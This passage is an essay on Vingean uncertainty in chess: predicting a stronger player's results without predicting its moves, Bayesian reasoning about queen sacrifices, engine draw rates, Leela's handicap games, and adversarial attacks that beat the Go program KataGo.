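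Vinge was pessimistic about predicting the future. In a 1993 symposium paper, he wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which their extrapolations led only to the unknowable. Yampolskiy quotes several people who disagreed, including the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics would still exclude some possibilities. Similarly, the rules of chess prevent even the strongest player from giving checkmate with a lone king.

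Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reply in two blog posts in October 2008. In one of them, *Expected Creative Surprises*, he observed that he can't predict a stronger player's moves but can predict that they will lead to his own defeat. The more a move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose.

The next day, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that one player is better than another if you can't tell their moves apart. He imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to distinguish between their levels of skill, so in any position he would predict the same move for both, the one that looks best to him. He concluded that his belief that Kasparov is better is about the probability of a win for Kasparov rather than a draw or a win for Mr. G. Even a spectator who understands very little of the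 game can test this belief.

Yudkowsky also compared the situation to getting a lift to the airport from a friend in a strange city. The passenger doesn't know whether his friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. This is unusual, because we normally predict where something will end up by working out the steps in between, or by using a formula that would predict those steps equally well. For example, if a coin on a table turns over once a minute, we can use the same rule to work out which side will be up after 99 minutes and after 100.

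Arbital later named this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As you come to believe that an agent is more capable, you become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result it will bring about. Someone in this state can still predict some moves, such as Kramnik's forced ones, and can still be wrong about the result.

### RandomBlue

A thought experiment in the Arbital entry distinguishes predicting a player's moves from predicting the game's result. It replaces Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue.

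1. You look at the position and give every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice.
2. RandomBlue draws a move at random, using exactly those probabilities.
3. The opponent replies, and you do the same for the new position.

RandomBlue is a hypothetical chess player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If you think Deep Blue has a 60% chance of castling, RandomBlue castles with a probability of 60%. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players in any position, yet you would expect Deep Blue to beat a strong opponent much more often than RandomBlue.

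Suppose that on each turn you assign a total probability of 10% to Deep Blue making moves that are in fact losing mistakes, and that the opponent always punishes them. RandomBlue, which picks its moves with your probabilities, then has about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of avoiding such mistakes for 40 turns. You may also believe, from Deep Blue's record, that Deep Blue makes a losing mistake only once in a thousand turns. That would give it about a 96% chance (0.999⁴⁰) of avoiding them for 40 turns.

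You can assign 10% probability to moves that are losing mistakes while believing that Deep Blue makes such a mistake only 0.1% of the time, because you don't know which moves are the mistakes. You might give 5% each to a rook move and a pawn move, thinking that Deep Blue would play either one only if it were good. If both are mistakes, RandomBlue still plays one of them on a tenth of its turns.

*Expected Creative Surprises* describes a system that draws its moves from Yudkowsky's forecasts for Kasparov. Yudkowsky remarked that the system would sometimes begin with a dreadful pawn move that the real Kasparov would never make. Some readers objected that he should then give that move a probability of zero, so that the system would never make it either. This is fair for an opening move that Yudkowsky already knows to be dreadful. But in most positions he can't tell which moves Kasparov would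 reject, so he has to give some probability to moves that turn out to be terrible.

RandomBlue's strength therefore depends on the forecaster's. If the forecaster assigns only 1% probability to losing mistakes on each turn, RandomBlue's chance of avoiding them for 40 turns rises from 1.5% to 67%. One reader imagined Kasparov forecasting his own moves, and expected the resulting system to play extremely well. If Kasparov could solve chess, the system would be exactly as strong as he was.

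At the other extreme, you could give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. Exactly one of them will be played, so the events you give a 5% chance are certain to happen 5% of the time, which is what it means for forecasts to be well calibrated. But a RandomBlue based on these forecasts would move at random. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated without knowing much about chess.

### The link between a move and its quality

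Suppose Deep Blue has two legal moves, A and B. One wins and the other loses, but you can't tell which is which, so you give each a 50% chance of being the winning move. You are certain that Deep Blue knows which move wins and will choose it, so you expect it to win even though you can't predict its move.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Plays A, and A wins | 50% | 25% |
| Plays A, and A loses | 0% | 25% |
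| Plays B, and B wins | 50% | 25% |
| Plays B, and B loses | 0% | 25% |
| Total chance of playing A | 50% | 50% |
| Total chance of playing the winning move | 100% | 50% |

You learn that A wins when Deep Blue plays it, but you learn nothing about A when RandomBlue plays it, because RandomBlue's random draw doesn't depend on which move is better. Your forecasts of the moves leave out this link between which move a player chooses and how good it is. After ten such choices, you would still be certain that Deep Blue was winning, but the probability that RandomBlue had chosen correctly every time would be only 1 in 1,024.

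Suppose you work out that A wins. You will predict with certainty that Deep Blue will play A, so RandomBlue, which chooses its moves according to your forecasts, will always play A too. Once you know the value of each move, the two players no longer differ.

In chess, a forecaster who could do enough arithmetic would have no such gap, even if she was sometimes unsure of Deep Blue's choice. She could write down her probabilities for both players' moves in every position, given the moves that led to it. Multiplying the probabilities along one line of play gives the probability of that game, and adding up the probabilities of all the games Deep Blue wins gives its chance of winning. RandomBlue moves with the same probabilities, so it has the same chance of winning.

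You can have different expectations for the two players only because you haven't done this sum, which would cover something like Shannon's 10¹²⁰ games. Doing it would reveal that your move forecasts imply that Deep Blue usually loses, contrary to what you believe. Your probabilities therefore break the standard axioms, although you can't tell exactly where. Giving up your confidence in Deep Blue would be the wrong way to restore consistency, since its record of winning is better evidence than your guesses about individual moves. It would be better to change the guesses, but you don't know how.

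Arbital attributes the gap to a lack of logical omniscience. That is right for chess, where the rules and the position determine the quality of every move, but not for the drive to the airport, where the passenger's problem is that he has no map. A driver who chose turns at random according to the passenger's probabilities would probably miss the airport, and even a logically omniscient passenger without a map would trust his friend more than that driver. The gap can arise whenever someone else knows better which actions will work, either because they have more facts or because they have drawn more conclusions from the same facts.

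Comparing a player with its randomized copy also helps answer an objection to *Belief in Intelligence*. One reader pointed out that nobody can predict a pinball's path, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader replied that if you know the probabilities of each bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. A ball that bounced at random with those probabilities would get there too. Unlike the prediction about the ball, the prediction that Kasparov will win depends on supposing that he is trying to win.

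A third reader offered a better counterexample, a thermostat. You can predict that a room will stay at 20 degrees without predicting when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The heating responds to whatever would change the temperature, just as a chess player responds to whatever the opponent does. The reader concluded that predicting results without predicting actions isn't mysterious. This seems correct, but anyone who knows the temperature and the setting can easily predict what the thermostat will do, while knowing the position and the rules of chess doesn't make Kasparov's moves easy to predict.

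### When a strong player offers a queen

If a player's choice of a move is evidence that the move is good, an observer can learn from the choice without analysing the move. Suppose your opponent leaves her queen where you can capture it. The offer is sound if it works even against your best reply, for example because capturing the queen allows checkmate. From experience, you think such an offer would be sound in about one in ten of the positions where a player could make it. A strong player usually notices these positions and hardly ever gives away her queen by mistake, while a weak player often misses them and sometimes blunders. The following figures are invented.

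| | Strong player | Weak player |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of offering the queen if it is sound | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of offering it if it is unsound | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Overall chance of the offer | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| Chance that the offer is sound, once made | 98% | 16% |

For the strong player, a sound offer has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and an unsound one 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. The chance that an offer is sound is therefore 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0009), or about 98%. For the weak player, these probabilities are 0.005 and 0.027, so the chance is 0.005/0.032, or about 16%.

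The queen offer is almost equally surprising from both players, since you would have expected it 5% of the time from the strong player and 3% from the weak one. But the strong player is 500 times as likely to make the offer when it is sound as when it isn't, while the weak player is less than twice as likely, so the offer is much better evidence of soundness when it comes from the strong player. A RandomBlue that chose its moves at random, using the probabilities you forecast for the strong player, would offer the queen 5.1% of the time whether or not the offer was sound. Its offer would therefore tell you nothing new about soundness, and you should still think that the offer had a one in ten chance of being sound.

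Arbital describes the general reasoning behind this. If Deep Blue chooses a move that you considered unlikely, it must have rated that move above every alternative, including the one you expected. The move you expected may be worse than you thought, but the chosen move also had to beat all the others, so it is probably much better than you thought. You can also learn from the moves a strong player rejects. If she ignores a pawn that she could apparently capture for free, capturing it may be a mistake.

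If you judge the offer 98% likely to be sound, you have good reason to look for the trap before taking the queen, even though you don't yet know what it is and may need several minutes to find it. If you judged the offer only 16% likely to be sound, you might check quickly and then take the queen.

You can also learn about the opponent. Suppose you are playing a stranger who is equally likely to be the strong player or the weak one. When she offers her queen, the chance that the offer is sound rises to 0.055/0.0829, or about 66%. If you then work out that it is sound, the chance that she is the strong player rises to 0.05/0.055, or about 91%. If you find that it is a blunder, that chance falls to about 3%.

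### What the opponent may know

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two ways of learning from an opponent's moves that are part of good chess but missing from standard search. When a move looks surprisingly bad, you should suspect that your opponent has seen tactics you are missing, and if it proves surprisingly good, you should raise your opinion of her skill.

Ngo adds that the strength of the evidence depends on what else the opponent could have played. A seemingly pointless queen sacrifice by someone with many good moves is probably a trap. The same sacrifice by someone who is already losing is weaker evidence of a trap, because she has little to lose by trying a trick. If the strong player in the queen-offer example is losing, and so makes unsound offers with probability 0.05 instead of 0.001, the chance that her offer is sound falls from 98% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%.

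A plain minimax search does not take the opponent's strength into account. It applies backward induction from positions a certain number of moves ahead, using estimates in place of their true values. A program that uses it therefore gives the position after the queen offer the same value whether a champion or a beginner made the offer, and it takes the queen if the trap lies one move beyond its search.

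A search to the end of the game would not have this weakness. Once you know the value of every position, you can't learn anything more about how good the opponent's moves are from seeing her choose them. What she might know matters only because a bounded player has to stop searching early.

Ngo suggests estimating each position's value given that the opponent has deliberately allowed you to reach it. He compares this to a model of financial markets in which a dealer sets the selling price of a share by estimating its value given that someone wants to buy it.

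The same reasoning applies to bets on a remote digit of π. Suppose half of your customers have computed the digit and buy only the winning ticket, while the rest choose one of the ten tickets at random. A request for the ticket on 7, which pays £1 if the digit is 7, raises its expected value above 10p. The probability that a customer knows the digit and asks for 7 is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and such a customer always wins. The probability that a customer is guessing and asks for 7 is also 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, but such a customer wins only a tenth of the time. Given the request, the chance that the digit is 7 is (0.05 + 0.005)/0.1, or 55%, so you should charge at least 55p.

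A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* proposed treating surprising moves as a case in which one side has more information. The reader thought the only way to avoid losing money to a better-informed bettor is to refuse some bets, which means setting different prices for buying and selling. Another reader replied that someone who does this will also turn down combinations of bets that are certain to make money. Both points can be true, and whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how many of the people offering bets know more than you do. A chess player doesn't have this option, because she has to make some move in reply.

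Ngo's proposal is hard to turn into a practical method. Ordinary search estimates a position from the positions that can follow it. To infer anything from the opponent's choice, you also have to consider the alternatives she rejected on the way to that position and estimate their values in the same way. Every estimate then depends on many others throughout the game tree.

Ngo thinks it may be better to start from positions in which your opponent's choice would hardly change your mind. For example, if you can see an immediate checkmate, your opponent has almost certainly made a mistake. If the chance that you have misread the board is only 1 in 10,000, even evidence as strong as the queen offer, with its ratio of 500 to 1, would raise the chance that your opponent is right to only about 5%. A player could use such reliable judgements to improve estimates of other positions, but he doesn't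 yet know how to do this in general.

Some work on chess programs has considered the opponent's limitations. In the doctoral thesis *Using Knowledge About the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen notes that researchers had generally kept Shannon's basic assumptions about programming a computer to play chess. Jansen drops the assumption that the two players are identical or similar.

### Aim, competence and effort

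The passenger on the way to the airport relies on his beliefs that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows enough about the city. These beliefs can be quite abstract, since the passenger doesn't need to know any of the streets. A spectator can similarly expect a stronger chess player to win only if he knows what she is aiming for, that she is competent in this kind of position, and that she is trying.

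A mistake about the aim can reverse the prediction. In the variant called losing chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins, so a player who offers a queen is often just trying to get rid of it. A spectator who didn't know the variant would misread every game at first. Arbital suggests that we can sometimes infer an aim from past results, if those results have a simple description. After watching a few games in which the experts kept getting rid of their pieces, the spectator might guess the aim and predict the next result without being able to predict any of the moves.

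The stronger player has to be competent in the current position and with the time available. A player with an excellent record in slow games may be less reliable with ten seconds left. If the queen offer comes in a type of position that the strong player often misjudges, her chance of making an unsound offer is higher than 0.001, and the offer is weaker evidence. Even a player who is competent in every type of position may fail to win, for instance if her position is already lost.

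Even a small doubt about whether a strong player is trying to win can make her moves much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she is letting you win, perhaps because you are a child, and that if she is, she offers her queen with a probability of 0.3 whether or not the offer is sound. Her overall chance of offering it is then 0.49 if it is sound and about 0.016 if it isn't. The chance that the offer is sound falls from 98% to about 77%. The drop is this large because a strong player who is trying rarely makes an unsound offer, so most of the unsound offers you would see come from games in which she is letting you win.

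## When superior calculation does not decide the game

Even a strong player may have no way to win. A child who has learned tic-tac-toe properly will at least draw against any opponent, including a computer that has searched the whole game.

The child needs to know only a few things. She completes a row when she can, blocks her opponent's when she must, and watches for moves that would threaten two rows at once. If her opponent opens in a corner, she takes the centre, because every other reply loses. If he opens in the centre, she takes a corner. The computer has worked out more than the child has, but none of the extra calculation can change the result, so it isn't the stronger player in this game. A beginner who knows less than the child is still at a disadvantage, because a random reply to a corner opening has only one chance in eight of keeping the draw.

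### Draws between the best programs

No player knows everything that matters in chess, but a player can still hold a drawn position by finding a drawing move every turn. Suppose the weaker side faces ten difficult decisions in such a position. A player who gets each one right 90% of the time holds the draw in 35% of games, and one who gets each right 99% of the time holds it in 90%. At 99.9%, the player holds it in 99% of games, so the stronger side gains very little by calculating further.

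The best chess engines seem to be close to this point. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) estimate that the draw rate approaches 90% when very strong, closely matched programs play long games from openings that favour neither side. The normal starting position is nearly balanced, with engines typically putting White ahead by only 0.15 to 0.20. Stockfish's own conversion of evaluations into result probabilities gives a draw rate of nearly 99% for a level position. Such high draw rates fit Shannon's guess that chess is a draw with perfect play, although two programs could also draw because both keep missing the same win.

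So many draws make it hard to find out which program is better. TCEC's organisers imagine a final of 100 games in which 95 are draws and the champion wins three games to two. One side must win at least three of the five decisive games, even if the programs are equally good. If the better program wins 60% of decisive games, it will lose a match like this about 32% of the time. With 35 decisive games, it will lose about 11% of the time.

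The championship therefore uses openings that favour one side, and each program plays both sides of every opening. In the upper leagues, the favoured side usually starts with an evaluation between 0.40 and 0.80, and sometimes above 1.00 in the final. The organisers aim for 65–80% draws in the final. Assigning the openings also adds variety. When the organisers let leading engines choose their own openings for 100 games, 88% of the games fell into five of the standard opening categories.

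If an opening is too one-sided, each program wins when it has the favored side and the two games end 1–1, which distinguishes the programs no better than two draws would. The most useful openings lie near the border between a draw and a win, where the better program may win with the favored side and draw with the other.

Even then, the difference can take many games to appear. In the 20th final, Stockfish played Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. According to Sadler, in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, each program won five of the first 70 games, and Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 to Leela's three. Stockfish won the 28th final against Leela 57.5–42.5 over 100 games, according to Lichess. That score corresponds to an Elo gap of only about 50 points.

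### Starting without a piece

In a handicap game, the stronger player starts from a position she ought to lose. In chess, for example, a player who gives knight odds starts without one of her knights. An extra knight would decide nearly every game between equal engines, so the side without it would almost certainly lose under perfect play, although nobody has proved this.

Leela now often wins when it gives odds to grandmasters, but it didn't at first. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), an ordinary version with adjusted settings lost 7–3 to David Navara in fast knight-odds games in March 2024. The developers then trained a neural network specially for odds games. In December 2024 this version beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, by 9.5 to 4.5. Leela won an earlier match against Aleksandr Lenderman by a wider margin, with 14 wins,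 two draws and two losses, in games where he had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move (Leela Chess Zero, *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, 2024).

Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who helps run these programs, has posted results for two players at several handicaps. He reported the matches of Hikaru Nakamura, among the best in the world at fast chess, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). He described the practice games of Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024). The result of Benjamin's slow match in January 2025 comes from a Vietnamese news report, VnExpress's *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*.

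| Player | Leela starts without | Player's time | Player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 2 out of 16 (12.5%) |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 4.5 out of 14 (32%) |
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet (very fast) | 50% |
| Benjamin | Knight | 10 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 8 out of 77 (10%) |
| Benjamin | Rook | 10 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 28% |
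| Benjamin | Queen | 10 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 94% |
| Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 4.5 out of 8 (56%) |

Nakamura did well compared with his peers. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 knight-odds games against the same version, with no wins. In an earlier post, Kaufman (2025) wrote that Leela had scored 8.5 out of 9 against Fabiano Caruana at three minutes plus two seconds a move.

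Benjamin won only one of his 77 faster games at knight odds, but he won the slow match, in which he had about seven times as long to think and Leela moved almost instantly. VnExpress reports that he repeated moves to draw three games in which he was ahead, so the narrow score probably understates his advantage. The organisers first planned to give him 90 minutes a game, but Kaufman recalls that Benjamin thought an hour would do just as well. With an extra knight, many moves win, so a player mostly needs to make sure he hasn't overlooked anything.

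### How a lost position can favour the better player

The novice in the counter game often lost to the expert from a winning pile because he missed a single good move. A chess player who is a rook ahead has more room for error because most moves may win, but he has to keep finding winning moves until the end of a much longer game.

An event in Jerusalem in November 2025 gives some idea of how accurately the weaker player has to play. Leela gave rook odds in 31 games to players who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. None was a grandmaster, and their average rating was 2166. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the humans' moves with Stockfish's analysis, using a Lichess measure of accuracy. No one won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%.

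In the games it won, Leela gradually overcame most of its disadvantage. It kept the position complicated until a serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then usually won through the opponent's further small errors. The five human winners simplified into winning endings. Leela therefore avoids even exchanges where it can. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4, because the same one-unit deficit is a larger share of the material when less remains.

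In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them played at three minutes a game. The organisers then added one second per move, which matters because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Grandmasters and international masters (the title below grandmaster) played over 400 games at this time limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, outscored Leela, by 20 to 14.

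If every move loses against perfect play, all of them have the same game value, and a player has to choose between them based on the mistakes the opponent is likely to make. Leela's success at odds therefore depends on more than searching further. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper about a new search method for Leela, reports that under the older method, Leela played better at odds as it examined more positions per move, but only up to about 800 positions for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Beyond that it began to play like ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds.

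A likely explanation is that a program that searches deeper finds the reply that defeats a trap and so rejects the trap, even though a human opponent would probably have missed that reply. The new method gained Leela about 150 rating points against people online. Here more calculation about the board made the results worse unless the program also allowed for the opponent's limits, as Jansen proposed.

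The advantage disappears if the handicap is large enough or the opponent has enough time. Benjamin scored 94% with an extra queen even at ten minutes a game. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated about 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, but only about 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero puts the difference at about 600 points, compared with roughly 500 for the same change of time limit in normal chess. An extra rook therefore seems worth more to people who have time to use it, as one would expect from Good's idea that material is worth more to better players.

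For slow games, the project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would have an even chance at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. These are rough figures from people who work on the program, and they will change as it improves. But even if they are off by several hundred points, a player can have an almost certainly winning position and still be expected to lose.

### Weak players who beat Go programs

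Benjamin won his first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which VnExpress describes as a long-standing weakness of chess engines. A player can be stronger overall and still be weak in some kinds of position. In Go, researchers have found programs that exploit such weaknesses almost every time.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

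The best-known version is the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

The counter game shows how this can happen. Suppose a program plays correctly from every pile except seven, where it takes one counter instead of three. Its opponent plays correctly with eight counters or fewer and moves at random above that. The program starts with 21 counters and takes one. Whatever the opponent does, the program brings the pile down to 16, 12 and then eight. The opponent now takes one, leaving seven, and the program mistakenly takes one, leaving six. The opponent takes two, leaving four, and goes on to win.

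This opponent always beats the program, although it knows far less about the game. Against a perfect player, it would win only one game in 81, even moving first from 21 counters, because it would have to guess correctly four times before the pile was small enough. Other opponents might miss the program's flaw. An expert who chose at random with eight counters left would leave seven only one time in three, and wouldn't know in advance that this was a good move.

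An attacker that can play the same program repeatedly will find such a flaw by trial and error. The random element that Shannon recommended does not protect a program that misplays a whole class of positions.

Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences.

- They trained the program on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack.
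- They alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them.
- They changed the design of the neural network.

Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. The program had apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning the general principle. In the counter game, correcting the move from seven would be enough, but in Go the same kind of problem arises in an enormous number of positions. These results date from 2024, so they don't show how well a Go program of 2026 would defend itself.

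A forecast from ordinary ratings would have been badly wrong here. By the Elo formula, a 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so the attacker's results against KataGo would place it far above KataGo, while its results against ordinary opponents would place it far below. Results can also form a cycle in which KataGo beats a human player, the human beats the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo. No ranking can then place every winner above the loser.

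A player who has computed more can therefore still lose. KataGo has computed far more about Go than the attacker has, but the attacker has found one weakness and can steer the game towards it. The consequences that matter depend partly on the positions the opponent can bring about. Ratings still predict results well when players meet the usual range of opponents, because few of those opponents know each other's weaknesses. When one player has prepared specifically for the other, the results of their earlier games are better evidence than ratings.

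### Learning what a program has worked out

Programs found the attack on KataGo by playing many games, and human experts could then learn it with far less work. A player who has computed less can catch up in this way if the stronger player's findings can be put into a form she can use. An idea that applies to many positions may help her in games that neither player has seen, while a good move in a single position is easy to pass on but rarely useful again.

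Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people ideas of this kind from AlphaZero. Since AlphaZero taught itself, it could have discovered things that people had missed. The researchers developed a method for extracting new concepts from the program and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters took part and became better at solving these positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that people lack but can learn.

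All four players improved, which makes it plausible that top players *can* learn such concepts. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. Showing that top players can learn these concepts also takes fewer examples than showing how much most of them would gain. But if only half of all top grandmasters were able to improve, a random sample of four would still all do so one time in 16, so we can't infer from the study how common the ability is. The players may also have improved through practice alone, since people tend to get better at any kind of puzzle that way. To separate this from learning the concept, one would have to compare them with similar players who had practised on other positions.

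Better puzzle scores don't necessarily lead to better results in games. During a game, a player has to notice for herself that a concept applies, and positions where it does may be rare. Her results could improve, but by too little to detect. If half of her games are draws, it would take about 5,000 games to clearly distinguish a one-percentage-point increase in her expected score from luck.
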